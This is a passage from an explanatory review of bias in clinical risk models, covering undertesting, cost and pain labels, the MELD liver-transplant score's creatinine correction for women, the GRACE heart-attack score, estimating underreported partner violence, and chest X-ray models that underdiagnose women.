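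Chang and colleagues then worked out when undertesting makes a model worse at ranking patients in one group than in another. If the groups have the same features and the same risk for any given set of features, no gap appears. If one group has more high-risk patients, undertesting that group can create a gap. In simulations, undertesting the lower-risk group left a gap of at most 0.01 in AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random ill patient above a random healthy one. If the same features imply different risks in the two groups, the proof that no gap appears requires doctors' testing decisions within each group to follow the order of patients' true risks.

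These results are reassuring only about how a model ranks patients. If doctors tested a random half of the ill patients in every group, a model could rank everyone correctly and still report half the true risk, which would matter for any decision that uses a fixed risk threshold. The proofs also assume that the features perfectly separate ill from healthy patients, which they don't in clinical data.

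Doctors' testing decisions may not match patients' actual risk. *Diagnosing Physician Error* (Mullainathan and Obermeyer, 2022) found that emergency doctors test low-risk patients too often for heart attacks and high-risk patients too rarely. Financial incentives alone can't easily explain both errors. The evidence suggests that doctors judge risk too simply and give too much weight to typical symptoms such as chest pain. A model that counted untested patients as healthy would then be especially likely to miss heart attacks with atypical symptoms.

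The size of the problem in practice is less clear. Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues (2024), in *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias*, compared Black and white patients in the emergency departments of two American teaching hospitals. The table gives the share of visits to the Boston hospital that included each test, after the team matched patients on age, sex, main complaint and triage score.

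| Test | White patients | Black patients |
|---|---|---|
| Complete blood count | 63.0% | 61.3% |
| Metabolic panel | 63.2% | 61.7% |
| Blood culture, for infection | 10.3% | 9.5% |
| Troponin, for heart damage | 17.2% | 19.3% |

Results in Michigan were similar. Before matching, the gap for blood counts in Boston was 9.1 percentage points, so most of it reflected differences between the patients who came in. The remaining gaps are small, and the one for troponin is in the opposite direction. Matching on triage score could have hidden some bias if nurses rated Black patients as less urgent, but the results barely changed without that matching. The bigger limitation is that the records don't show which patients needed a test.

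Stroke offers a way round this because later events can reveal a stroke that the doctor missed. In *Disparate Treatment and Outcomes in Emergency Departments*, Philip and Ozkaya (2024) used Florida data to estimate that emergency doctors missed strokes about twice as often in Black patients as in others, mostly because they tested Black patients less. Undertesting for some serious illnesses may therefore be much worse than general testing rates suggest.

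Researchers have tried several ways to learn about untested patients. In lecture slides on heart attacks, Obermeyer (2023) says that 98% to 99% of emergency patients go untested, and proposes looking for later signs of a missed attack and using near-random variation in who gets tested. Chang and Wiens (2024), in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, instead treat an untested patient's illness as unknown. Their method alternates between estimating the missing labels and refitting the model. In synthetic data and a sepsis task, it narrowed gaps between groups without reducing overall accuracy. Like any such method, it requires assumptions about why doctors tested some patients and not others.

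### Clinicians' ratings and uneven instruments

Developers often train image-reading models on experts' opinions. The 2023 slides list models for diabetic eye disease, heart tracings and pathology samples, and argue that such models learn "how to automate human judgment". If experts rate the same disease as milder in one group, the label will understate that group's disease, and a model that agrees with the experts will repeat their error. Adding more experts cancels out individual quirks but not the effects of shared prejudice or faulty training.

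An instrument can also work differently in different groups. Suppose doctors test 80% of ill patients in both groups, but the test detects 90% of cases in one group and 70% in the other. The records then contain 72% of the first group's illness and 56% of the second's. Testing everyone would eliminate undertesting but raise these figures only to 90% and 70%. Repeating the test might not help either, because the same patients could test negative each time.

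### When an extra feature makes the score worse

Many developers give a model every available feature, on the reasoning that useful ones improve it and useless ones do no harm. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues show that this can fail with a proxy label. Suppose a model predicts cost from a patient's current illnesses, and its developers consider adding her past spending. In simplified notation, adding the feature changes the model's average squared error about the target by

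V − 2K

V is the amount by which the new feature reduces the model's error about the label. K measures how much the new scores and the target rise and fall together among patients who are alike on all the other features (their average covariance). The feature improves predictions of the target only if K is more than half of V. V is positive whenever the feature changes any predictions, so if K is zero or negative, adding the feature makes predictions of the target worse, however much it improves predictions of the label.

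In the simplest case, where the score is linear in the feature, developers should leave the feature out unless it raises the target by more than half as much as it raises the score. Suppose an extra $1,000 of past spending adds 0.5 to the score. Developers should then include past spending only if, among patients with the same recorded illnesses, an extra $1,000 is associated with more than 0.25 of extra need, measured on the same scale.

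The paper's main example comes from criminal justice. Two people have the same number of past arrests, but one lives in a heavily policed area. That person is more likely to be arrested again, yet probably committed fewer crimes to get the same record. If neighbourhood has little effect on behaviour, adding it to a model improves predictions of arrest but worsens predictions of crime. Similarly, a patient who rarely sees doctors but has as many recorded diagnoses as a frequent visitor may well be sicker, because doctors had fewer chances to diagnose her. Her lower past spending would still reduce her score.

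For their health-care example, the researchers used the synthetic version of the 2019 data, released to protect patients' privacy. They trained two models to predict future cost. The larger used 150 predictors, including past spending, age, sex and race, while the smaller used 128, all measures of current health. Among the patients each model ranked highest, the researchers counted those who had at least three chronic diseases the following year. The smaller model found more of these patients at every programme size and also selected more Black patients.

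The example shows that a worse predictor of cost can be a better guide to need. The researchers removed the 22 extra predictors together, so the example doesn't show which of them made the larger model a worse guide to need. The comparison also somewhat favoured the smaller model, because its inputs measured current health and the test of need was a count of recorded diseases. Still, the result gives some support to Rode and Leida's suggestion that Milliman's cost models avoided racial bias partly because they did not use past costs.

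The rule is hard to apply because developers can calculate how a feature relates to the label, but not how it relates to the target unless they have measured the target. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest obtaining the true outcome for a subset of people, or simulating it under a range of plausible assumptions. They advise particular caution with features that have no direct connection to the risk. Removing features is a reasonable fallback when no better label exists.

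### Changing the label

A more direct remedy is to include a measure of health in the label, as the manufacturer and the 2019 researchers did when they combined predicted health with predicted cost. Suppose the label in the illustrative model is half need and half cost. The group factors become 1 and 0.9, so at a score of 4 the average need is 4 in the first group and 4.4 in the underserved group, and the gap falls from 25% to 11%. A health measure with its own errors would narrow the gap less. If it captured only 80% of the underserved group's need, as cost does, the gap would stay at 25%.

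Developers need a way to compare candidate labels before they build a full model. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* (Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) proposes a measure called AEquity. The researchers take a small sample with equal numbers from each group and use a candidate label to pick out the high-risk patients. A small neural network then learns to compress each patient's data and reconstruct it. The researchers use the rate at which its errors shrink as the sample grows to estimate how many patients it needs from each group. The estimate is higher for a group whose data are more varied or harder to learn. If a label picks out similar patients in both groups, the two estimates should be close.

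The team tried this on 1,024 patients from the 2019 data. With total cost as the label, the estimates for high-risk Black and white patients differed by 0.47 on a logarithmic scale, so one group needed about 1.4 times as many patients as the other. Avoidable cost also produced a significant difference. With active chronic conditions as the label, the difference was too small to distinguish from zero. An ordinary comparison of the three models' accuracy would not have singled out the cost labels.

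AEquity can also indicate whether a model needs more data from one group, which is a different problem from a bad label. When the team used it to choose which patients to add to a chest X-ray dataset, the gap in accuracy between Black and white patients shrank by 29% to 96.5%, depending on the finding. The team did not check the X-rays for label bias because it had no better labels to compare with.

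AEquity would miss a biased label if two groups were equally varied but one was much sicker, and it could wrongly flag a sound label if a disease really does take more varied forms in one group. In the cost example, the researchers also already knew the answer. AEquity seems most useful as an inexpensive way to flag labels that deserve a closer look. Gulamali and colleagues acknowledge that someone still has to find a better label to replace a distorted one, which can be slow and expensive.

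### Knee X-rays and reported pain

A study of knee osteoarthritis, a gradual deterioration of the joint, shows how much researchers can learn by changing the label. Black patients in the United States report more knee pain than white patients, even when radiologists give their X-rays the same severity grade. The extra pain may come from outside the knee, for instance from stress, or from something in the knee that the grade misses. Researchers developed the standard grade decades ago in white British populations, so both the scale itself and clinicians' ratings on it could be flawed.

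To separate the explanations, the team trained a neural network on 25,049 X-rays from 2,877 people to predict each patient's reported pain from the X-ray alone. They then tested the network on another 1,295 people and measured how much of the pain gap between groups disappeared after adjusting for severity. The gaps below are in points on a 100-point scale.

| Groups compared | Gap in pain | Share explained by radiologists' grade | Share explained by the network |
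|---|---|---|---|
| Black and other patients | 10.6 | 9% | 43% |
| Lower-income and other patients | 4.2 | 16% | 32% |
| Patients without a degree and graduates | 5.3 | 8% | 30% |

Reported pain depends on mood, work and much else besides joint damage. It was still usable as a label for joint damage because the network received only the X-ray, so it could learn only the part of pain that shows in the image. The network might have inferred a patient's race from the X-ray and guessed her pain from that, but even among patients of the same race, its predictions tracked pain better than the grade did.

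Slides published by the National Academies contrast this result with that of the cost algorithm under the heading "Choice of label dictates outcome". A network trained on radiologists' grades would have missed whatever the grades missed. Using pain as the label let the researchers find signs of damage that the grading system left out.

More varied data helped once the label was better. A network trained without Black patients explained 2.3 times as much of the racial gap as the radiologists' grade did, while networks trained on mixed samples of the same size averaged 4.9 times as much.

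Patients with worse grades are more likely to get a knee replacement. The team simulated a rule that offers surgery to people with severe pain and severe damage. Replacing the grade with the network's measure raised the share of Black patients' knees that qualified from 11% to 22%. No one knows whether those patients would benefit from surgery. The network explained only 16% of the variation in pain between individuals, compared with 10% for the grade, and the researchers could not identify which features of the knee it used. More than half of the racial gap in pain also remained unexplained, so causes outside the knee may still matter a good deal.

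### The objection that every label is a proxy

All these replacements are proxies too. A count of chronic conditions depends on who gets a diagnosis, and a pain score depends on how patients describe their pain. Obermeyer and colleagues write of health that "there is no single, precise way to measure it". A summary on the website of the Montreal AI Ethics Institute goes further and argues that doctors really want to predict the diagnosis a patient would receive if everyone had timely and accurate tests, but no hospital has records of such diagnoses for all its patients.

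Even if no label is perfect, some are better than others, and the errors that matter for bias are those that differ between groups. A label that captured only half of each group's need (a = 0.5 for both) would understate everyone's need, but patients with the same score would still be equally ill on average. Cost, with factors of 1 and 0.8, captures more need overall but is biased. Developers should therefore look for a label whose errors are similar across groups, even if another label is more complete or easier to predict.

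The objection still has some force, because developers usually can't tell from the records how similar those errors are. Comparing several labels helps only if their errors have different causes. If underserved patients see doctors less often, their bills, diagnoses and blood tests may all understate how sick they are, and agreement among the three would be weak evidence that any of them is accurate. A patient's own account of her pain is a useful check partly because it doesn't depend on whether a doctor ordered a test.

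The best evidence would come from carefully measuring the target in a random sample of each group, including people who had not sought care. A few hundred thorough examinations might be too few to train a model, but they could give a rough estimate of *a* for each candidate label, and so show whether cost, diagnoses or something else comes closest to treating the groups alike.

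## Risk scores that use stand-ins for women's illness

Features, like labels, can be stand-ins that distort a score. If a feature measures something different in women and men, the score may misjudge women even when its label, such as death, is hard to get wrong. The best-studied example is the score that ranks American patients waiting for a liver transplant.

### Creatinine and the queue for a liver

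The Model for End-Stage Liver Disease (MELD) uses routine blood tests to estimate how likely a patient with liver failure is to die within three months. Since 2002 the United States has used it to rank patients waiting for a donated liver. Scores run from 6 to 40, and patients with higher scores are offered livers first.

One of the tests measures creatinine, a waste product of muscle that healthy kidneys clear from the blood. A high level suggests failing kidneys, which make death more likely. But women tend to have less muscle than men and so produce less creatinine. A woman's level can therefore look reassuring even when her kidneys are as bad as those of a man with a higher level. In *MELD 3.0 and PELD-CR 12 Month Monitoring Report*, an official review for the American transplant network, Plasencia (2025) gives this as the reason the score may have put women at a disadvantage.

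In the original formula, the creatinine part of the score was:

9.57 × ln(creatinine in mg/dL)

Suppose a man and a woman have kidneys that work equally poorly, but his creatinine is 2.0 and hers is 1.6. He gets 6.6 points and she gets 4.5. Because the formula uses a logarithm, she gets 2.1 fewer points whenever her level is 20% below his, within the range that the formula counts. *Sex-based survival disparities persist in liver transplantation* (Di Napoli, Nydam and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the error lowered women's scores by up to 2.4 points.

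Large American studies found that women on the liver transplant waiting list had 30% higher odds of dying than men. *Validation of MELD3.0 in 2 centers from different continents* reports that women received transplants at a rate 9% below men's before MELD was introduced and 14% below afterwards. MELD replaced doctors' subjective descriptions with blood tests, and this seems to have made women's position worse.

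The harm varied by country. *GEMA-Na and MELD 3.0 severity scores to address sex disparities* found that women in Spain, which has the world's highest rate of organ donation from deceased donors, had a 57% higher risk than men of dying or leaving the waiting list because their condition had worsened. In Germany, MELD's introduction also reduced women's chances of a transplant. But *Systematic Sex-Based Inequity in the MELD Score-Based Allocation System for Liver Transplantation* found that two years after joining the list, 23.9% of women and 24.3% of men had died or become unfit for surgery.

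Creatinine is only one of the causes. Women are smaller on average, and many donated livers are too big for them. Some patients also get extra "exception" points for conditions that the blood tests don't capture, and the most important of these, liver cancer, is more common in men.

### Results since MELD 3.0

In July 2023 the American network switched to MELD 3.0, which gives every adult woman an extra 1.33 points. It also adds the blood protein albumin, changes the weights of the other tests, and caps creatinine at 3.0 instead of 4.0.

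A fixed bonus suits this kind of error, because adding points to a logarithm has the same effect as multiplying the creatinine level. With the original weight, 1.33 points is what a 15% rise in creatinine would add. The woman in the example would need a 25% rise to match the man, so the bonus makes up well over half of her shortfall. (This is a rough comparison, since MELD 3.0 also changed the weight.)

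Several teams have compared the periods before and after the switch. Plasencia looked at the first 12 months. *Updated Model Reduces Liver Transplant Disparities for Women* describes a study by Allison Kwong of Stanford, who had helped develop the new score. The article is a press release from AASLD, the American liver specialists' association, that the magazine Hep reprinted. Di Napoli and colleagues measured survival in the 180 days after patients joined the list.

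| Measure | Women, before and after | Men, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Share of departures from the list that were for a deceased donor's liver (Plasencia) | 59.5%, 65.8% | 65.1%, 67.7% |
| Median score at transplant (Plasencia) | 29, 28 | 27, 27 |
| Died or became too sick within 90 days (Hep) | 14.4%, 9.1% | 9.9%, 7.7% |
| Survived 180 days (Di Napoli and colleagues) | 92.94%, 92.26% | 93.89%, 92.77% |

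Women's access to transplants clearly improved in the first year, but the evidence on deaths is less consistent. Kwong said that "waitlist mortality and transplant rates between men and women are the same", while Plasencia found no statistically significant change in how often patients died or became too sick for surgery.

The figures reported by Di Napoli and colleagues don't really support their claim that MELD 3.0 is a failure. The survival gap between women and men narrowed from 0.95 to 0.51 percentage points, although survival fell slightly for both. Their two groups are also hard to compare. They describe each as covering 443 days of new listings, but the dates they give cover about 320 and 415 days. They also stopped following patients who left the list, so they would not count the death of a woman whom doctors had just removed for being too sick.

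The early gains may not have lasted. Tanaka, Shane and Lai (2025), in *Sex and body size disparities under MELD 3.0*, followed 60,159 candidates day by day and compared changes in women's and men's chances of a transplant. Before the switch, women's odds were 14% lower than men's. At the switch, their odds rose by 36% relative to men's, but three months later the gain had shrunk to 18%. By September 2024, women's relative odds were an estimated 19% below their starting point, though this figure comes from a fitted trend and is less certain than the early gains.

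Tanaka and colleagues also found that adjusting for height eliminated the difference in transplant rates between women and men. If body size is the main obstacle, a better measure of kidney function can only partly close the gap. Di Napoli and colleagues cite an estimate that giving the shortest 8% of female candidates one or two extra points would be enough to reduce their deaths. MELD 3.0's developers considered height but chose sex because they found that sex had a larger and more consistent effect.

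### A heart attack score developed mostly on men

Creatinine causes a similar problem in GRACE, a score that estimates a patient's chance of dying in hospital after a heart attack. When that chance is above 3%, guidelines recommend early invasive treatment, in which doctors examine the heart's arteries and reopen them if necessary. The score uses eight inputs, including age, heart rate, blood pressure and creatinine, but not sex. Its developers used data mainly from men.

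*Sex-specific evaluation and redevelopment of the GRACE score* (Wenzl, Kraler and colleagues, 2022) tested version 2.0 of the score on 420,781 patients in the United Kingdom and Switzerland. All had a heart attack or unstable angina without ST elevation, the change on a heart tracing that usually signals a completely blocked artery. The score's AUC, a measure of how well it ranks patients by risk, was 0.86 for men and 0.82 for women. The score underestimated deaths in both sexes, but more so in women, which put some high-risk women below the 3% threshold.

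In the British data, a standard estimate of kidney function that adjusts for sex was worse for women than for men (62 against 73, where higher is better). Creatinine alone would suggest that the women had healthier kidneys, because their median level was 0.9, compared with 1.1 in men. The other inputs also related to death differently in the two sexes. Heart rate, for example, had a larger effect on the predictions for men.

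To fix this, the team trained separate machine learning models for women and men. The new version, GRACE 3.0, uses the same eight inputs plus the old score's estimate. In Swiss patients whose data the team had not used for training, its AUC was 0.91 for men and 0.87 for women. Both figures were higher than the old score's, but GRACE 3.0 still performed worse for women.

The change in who is classed as high-risk matters more for treatment. In the British test group, GRACE 3.0 moved 7.9% of women into the high-risk group and 2.7% out of it. For men, it moved 3.6% in and 5.8% out. The effect on Swiss women was much smaller, with 5.6% moving in and 4.8% moving out.

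Three years later, in *Extension of the GRACE score for non-ST-elevation acute coronary syndrome*, Wenzl, Kofoed and colleagues used data on 609,063 patients from ten countries and found that GRACE 3.0 again predicted hospital deaths well. But they note that, in combined analyses including randomised trials, early invasive treatment helped patients above the old score's threshold no more than those below it. They therefore used a Danish trial to train another model that directly predicts the benefit of early treatment. In 1,036 patients from hospitals that had not supplied its training data, those with a high predicted benefit had 40% fewer deaths and serious heart problems with early treatment, while the rest gained nothing measurable. Some women whose risk GRACE 2.0 underestimated may have missed useful treatment, but a more accurate estimate of their risk of death does not show which ones.

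### Partner violence that doctors don't record

MELD and GRACE both use death as the label, but for intimate partner violence, the label itself is unreliable. According to *A Novel Technique to Identify Intimate Partner Violence in a Hospital Setting*, one in four American women and one in nine men experience a severe form of it at some point, yet doctors correctly diagnose only about 25% of the cases they see. A model trained on those diagnoses would count most victims as unharmed. If doctors also recognise abuse more often in some groups than in others, the records will misrepresent which groups suffer the most abuse.

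Shanmugam, Hou and Pierson (2024), in *Quantifying disparities in intimate partner violence*, developed a method called PURPLE that estimates how much commoner abuse is in one group than in another, without knowing how common it is in either. It splits the chance of a diagnosis into two parts:

P(diagnosed | symptoms, group) = P(abused | symptoms) × c

Here c is the share of a group's true cases that doctors diagnose. The method assumes that every recorded case is real, that doctors are equally likely to diagnose every true case within a group, and that the same symptoms imply the same chance of abuse in every group.

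Suppose two groups each make 10,000 visits to an emergency department, and that abuse causes 40% of the visits with suspicious injuries and 4% of the rest.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Visits with suspicious injuries | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Other visits | 8,000 | 9,000 |
| True cases | 1,120 | 760 |
| Share of true cases diagnosed (c) | 20% | 40% |
| Recorded cases | 224 | 304 |

The records show abuse as about a quarter less common in group A than in group B, although it is actually 47% more common. A researcher who sees only the symptoms and diagnoses can still discover this. Among patients with suspicious injuries, doctors diagnose abuse in 8% of group A and 16% of group B. Among patients without them, they diagnose it in 0.8% and 1.6%. If the same symptoms indicate abuse equally often in both groups, doctors must be diagnosing group A's true cases at half the rate of group B's.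 Doubling group A's recorded cases gives 448, compared with 304 in group B, which is the correct ratio of 1.47.

The researcher still can't tell how many cases there are, because the records would be the same if the diagnosis rates were 10% and 20% and there were twice as much abuse in both groups.

The weak point is the assumption about symptoms. Even if doctors were equally good at spotting abuse in both groups, the records would look the same if a given injury were half as likely to come from abuse in group A. The team suggests checking whether a more flexible model fits the diagnoses better, and whether the predicted diagnosis rates are accurate in each group. Neither check would reveal this problem, because both explanations predict the same diagnoses.

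The assumption is probably false when the method compares women with men. In *Quantifying inequality in underreported medical conditions*, an earlier version of the paper, Shanmugam and Pierson (2021) point out that partner violence is more likely to have caused a woman's injuries than the same injuries in a man. They show that the method would then give only a lower bound on how much more common abuse is among women. They did not make this comparison with real patients, because they limited their hospital data to women, as researchers know less about the symptoms of abuse in men.

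The published study used 293,297 visits to a Boston emergency department and a national sample of 33.1 million visits. It found more abuse among patients who were on Medicaid, unmarried, not white, or living in cities or poorer areas. With the correction, abuse became steadily less common as income rose, as in earlier research, while the uncorrected diagnoses showed no consistent pattern with income. That agreement with earlier research is encouraging, but nobody knows the true rates in these data. Doctors also surely recognise some kinds of injury more readily than others, contrary to the second assumption.

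In *Leveraging multimodal machine learning for accurate risk identification of intimate partner violence*, Gu, Villalobos Carballo and colleagues (2026) trained models to detect abuse using a different label, based on records of women who had sought help at a hospital's domestic abuse centre. This label depends less on whether a doctor suspected abuse and more on whether a woman felt able to ask for help.

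### Whether a cost label disadvantages women

The 2019 study did not test whether its cost algorithm, which used sex as an input, was also biased against women. Women often have higher average medical spending than men, partly because of pregnancy and childbirth, so a model that predicts cost might even favour them.

But higher average spending doesn't rule out bias, since the Black patients in that study also cost more on average than the white patients. The relevant measure is spending per unit of need, the factor *a* in the algebra of cost labels.

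Suppose average spending is 10% higher for women than for men. If women and men have the same average need, spending per unit of need (*a*) is 10% higher for women, and women will be about 9% less ill than men with the same score. If women's average need is 20% higher, *a* is lower for women, and they will be about 9% sicker than men with the same score. The bias is in opposite directions even though average spending is the same in both cases.

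Including sex as an input does not prevent either bias. The model learns what women and men each tend to cost, so it predicts costs accurately for both. If less is spent on one sex for the same level of need, that sex then gets lower scores for that need.

The direction of any bias may also vary with the type of care. Women in Veenhuizen and O'Malley's review had lower odds than men of having a procedure to reopen a heart artery, but higher odds of receiving dementia drugs. If those differences don't reflect need, a model trained on the cost of heart care could understate women's needs, while one trained on the cost of dementia care could overstate them. Maternity care raises a separate problem, because a healthy pregnancy can cost a lot without leaving a woman in need of a programme for chronic illness.

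Researchers could test for gender bias by repeating the 2019 study's main test with women and men in place of Black and white patients. The synthetic version of the study's data includes sex, so a rough first attempt would not require new records. Choosing a fair measure of health would be harder. The original study checked recorded diagnoses against blood tests, including measures of kidney function and anaemia, but those tests need more care when comparing women with men. Creatinine, the kidney measure, makes women's kidneys look healthier than they are, and women's normal levels of haemoglobin, the measure of anaemia, are lower than men's. An auditor who applied one scale to everyone could find a bias that wasn't there or miss a real one.

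### Whether sex belongs in the formula

The argument for including sex in a formula is strongest when the label is accurate but one of the inputs is not. MELD's label was death, and women were dying more often than their blood tests implied. Removing the 1.33 points added for women would not make the score neutral, because creatinine would still understate their kidney dysfunction.

Including sex in a risk model is most dangerous when the label is wrong. Suppose women and men have the same 10% risk of a disease, but doctors diagnose 80% of men's cases and only 60% of women's. A model that includes sex will learn a risk of 8% for men and 6% for women, repeating the doctors' underdiagnosis of women. With equal numbers of women and men, and no other clues to sex, a model without it would give everyone 7%, which is still too low but equally wrong for both. QRISK3 could have this problem because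 it has a separate equation for women and uses recorded diagnoses as its label. The size of the problem would depend on how many cases doctors miss in each sex.

GRACE lies somewhere in between. It predicts death, which hospitals record reliably but which depends partly on a patient's treatment. In the British data, 48.5% of women had an X-ray of their heart arteries, compared with 61.9% of men. *Além do Escore GRACE SCA*, a Brazilian paper on heart attacks with ST elevation, notes that it remains unclear how much of women's worse outcomes is due to biology and how much to unequal care. If undertreatment explains some of the deaths, a sex-specific score will partly measure that undertreatment.

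A higher predicted risk could still help women, because a high GRACE score is a reason to treat someone sooner. The same prediction could harm them if doctors used it to decide who was too frail for an operation. Whether a sex term entrenches a disparity therefore depends on how doctors use the score and where the extra risk comes from.

A sex term can also be too blunt. Wenzl and colleagues found that women's higher death rate disappeared after adjusting for age, other illnesses and similar differences, so adding fixed points for women would have been a poor repair for GRACE, and separate weights made more sense. MELD 3.0 gives the same extra points to a tall, muscular woman as to a small, frail one, and none to a man whose frailty also makes his creatinine misleading. This matters because there are not enough livers, and moving one patient up the waiting list moves another down.

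Another option is to measure kidney function better. GEMA-Na, a rival to MELD, uses an estimate of kidney function instead of creatinine. In the Spanish study, both GEMA-Na and MELD 3.0 corrected the disadvantage to women, and GEMA-Na predicted outcomes more accurately. But the usual formulas for estimating kidney function from creatinine include sex, so this moves the sex term into the kidney estimate. That still seems an improvement, because the correction then applies only to the measurement that needs it.

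Developers also have to decide what "sex" means for each patient. The American transplant network added a field called "sex for the purposes of adult MELD calculation", which staff fill in after consulting the patient. A candidate whose recorded sex at birth was male can choose "female" if, for example, she takes feminising hormones. This fits the correction's purpose reasonably well, since hormones affect muscle mass, but a two-option field can only approximate how much muscle someone has.

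A correction can go out of date as patients and their treatment change. In *MELD 3.i*, Tanaka, Lai and colleagues (2025) propose updating the score's weights continuously as new data arrive. In their first test, the updated score improved the classification of a net 3.1% of the patients who died, all of them women.

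## Diagnostic models that miss illness more often in women

MELD and GRACE have only a handful of inputs, so researchers could trace a woman's misleading score to her creatinine. Models that analyze scans or whole patient records learn their own features from thousands of examples, which makes the cause of a gap between women and men harder to find. The training data may contain too few women, the labels may miss women's illness (label choice bias), or the disease may be harder to detect in women from the data the model receives. Each cause needs a different fix, and many of the gaps researchers have measured have little to do with the labels.

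### Too few women in the training data

In *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*, Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020) tested the first cause. They trained neural networks to recognise 14 chest diseases in the NIH dataset, a public American collection of 112,120 X-rays. They varied the share of training images that came from women from 0% to 100% in steps of 25 percentage points, keeping the number of images and the number of cases of each disease the same. They repeated the experiment on 20 random splits of the data and measured the AUC separately for women and men.

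Networks trained only on men's X-rays did worse on women's X-rays than networks trained only on women's, and the reverse was true for men. Networks trained on data with 25% women performed significantly worse on women, on average, than those trained on an even mix. The even mix worked about as well for women as training on women alone. The same pattern appeared with two other network designs and in a second image collection, CheXpert.

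Only the mix of patients changed, so it must explain the drop in performance. The drop affected both sexes, which is also evidence against a labelling problem, since labels that missed women's illness would not make a network trained on women do badly on men.

Models trained on patient records can also perform worse on the sex missing from their training data. *Developing deep learning-based strategies to predict the risk of hepatocellular carcinoma* describes models that predict liver cancer in people with fatty liver disease. One trained on men had an AUC of 0.927 in men and 0.834 in women. Another, trained on women, had an AUC of 0.838 in women and 0.773 in men. Training on both sexes worked better than training on either alone.

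Real X-ray collections are much less imbalanced than those used in these experiments. Women account for 43.5% of the images in the NIH dataset and about 40% in CheXpert, so a shortage of women probably worsens models trained on them only slightly. The shortage is a bigger worry in fields where datasets include few women. In one earlier study of liver cancer risk, 94.4% of the patients were men.

A shortage of women in the data nevertheless remains a popular explanation. In September 2026, the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology in Germany took up unequal accuracy in *AI in Medicine*, under the headline "Accurate, But Not for Everyone" (Schroeder, 2026). Researchers at the same institute had already studied "digital patient twins", computer models that simulate one person's health and response to treatment. In *Toward demographic robustness in digital patient twins*, Mahr, Hebich and Weinberger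 (2025) argue that these projects often overrepresent men and that this can lead to misdiagnosis.

This opinion piece draws on other people's evidence. Its examples have different causes, so adding more women to the training data would not fix all of them. Doctors under-recognise one form of heart failure in women, which would distort any label based on their diagnoses. Models of blood sugar control lack a feature for changes over the menstrual cycle. Speech-based models underdiagnose depression in women, which could come from the data, the labels or the voices themselves.

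### Liver disease and blood tests

Liver disease models show how hard it can be to explain why a model performs differently for women and men. In *Investigating for bias in healthcare algorithms*, Straw and Wu (2022) rebuilt published models of four standard types that used the Indian Liver Patient Dataset, a widely used set of blood test results in which most patients are men. They trained each model on the original data and on data balanced by sex, with and without first selecting the most useful features, and ran every experiment 100 times.

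Overall accuracy ranged from 71% to 79%, in line with the published results. But the earlier papers did not report that all four types of model missed disease more often in women. *Healthcare in Europe* reports error rates of 44% for women and 23% for men.

The shortage of women is an obvious possible cause, but the blood tests may also contribute. According to *Hybrid intelligent systems for liver disease prediction*, older men tend to have higher levels of albumin, bilirubin and the liver enzyme ALT, while women often have higher levels of the enzyme ALP. When the researchers trained separate models by age and gender, the most informative tests differed between groups. A model that applies one rule to everyone could therefore misinterpret women's results even if every label were correct, much as MELD did with their creatinine.

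A small 2026 study comes closer to isolating a difference in how hard a disease is to detect in women and men. *Artificial intelligence predicts sex-specific risk of metabolic dysfunction-associated steatotic liver disease* trained models to detect fatty liver disease from routine clinical data. The training set had more women than men, 185 against 127, and the labels came from ultrasound scans rather than earlier diagnoses. Even so, the best model trained for women had an AUC of 0.681, compared with 0.793 for men.

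Neither a shortage of women nor undertesting easily explains that result. Routine data may be less informative about liver fat in women. But the test set contained only 79 women and 55 men, so chance could account for much of the gap, and the AUCs for judging disease severity were almost equal (0.718 and 0.723).

### Women wrongly called healthy on chest X-rays

The best-known evidence of missed illness comes from Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*. They trained networks on the NIH dataset, CheXpert, MIMIC-CXR, and all three combined. The combined set had 707,626 images from 129,819 patients. For each training set, they averaged five networks that differed only in their random starting point. The underdiagnosis rate was the share of ill patients whom the network labelled "no finding", meaning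 that the X-ray shows no disease.

In MIMIC-CXR, the rate was higher for women than for men, and it was also higher for Black and Hispanic patients, people under 20, and those on Medicaid. Patients in more than one of these groups often had even higher rates. Hispanic women, for example, had a higher rate than white women. The rate was also higher for women in CheXpert and in the combined data, but it was higher for men in the NIH dataset. This reversal is hard to interpret because the NIH hospital admits only patients whose illnesses its researchers are studying, and the dataset's "no finding" label covers a different list of diseases.

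A lack of women in the data can't be the main cause of the underdiagnosis. Women made up 48% of the MIMIC-CXR data, where they were underdiagnosed, and only 43.5% of the NIH data, where they were not.

Groups that the networks more often misclassified as healthy were also less often misclassified as ill, so the errors weren't random noise. In 2025, *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* found the same inverse pattern in a newer kind of system that links images to text. In MIMIC-CXR, the system's underdiagnosis rate differed by about 20 percentage points between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40, so an average for all women can hide large differences between age groups.

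Whether women come out worse depends partly on the question. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues also calculated how often patients whom the network called healthy were in fact ill, and by that measure women tended to do better than men. An invented example shows how both can be true:

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Ill | 300 | 500 |
| Ill but called healthy | 90 (30% of the ill) | 125 (25% of the ill) |
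| Healthy and called healthy | 595 | 400 |
| Chance that someone called healthy is ill | 13% | 24% |

The network misses a larger share of ill women than of ill men, but a woman it calls healthy is less likely to be ill than a man it calls healthy. Error rates and predictive values conflict in this way whenever base rates differ. In triage, patients called healthy wait longer, so the share of ill patients missed seems more important.

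### One threshold for both sexes

A model can miss illness more often in women even if its X-ray scores rank patients equally accurately within each sex. If it gives women lower scores overall and the same threshold applies to everyone, it will miss a larger share of ill women than ill men and raise fewer false alarms about healthy women than healthy men.

In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026), Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues tested how common this is. They built 117 chest X-ray models from nine publicly available image-processing networks and 13 findings, such as fluid around the lungs. Each model had one threshold, set to catch 80% of cases in a validation sample. The table shows how many models had a statistically significant difference between women and men within each dataset.

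| Dataset | Models tested | Difference in AUC | Difference in false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | 117 | 0 | 93 |
| CheXpert | 117 | 0 | 55 |
| PadChest (Spain) | 54 | 8 | 46 |
| VinDr-CXR | 90 | 0 | 36 |
| NIH | 54 | 0 | 0 |

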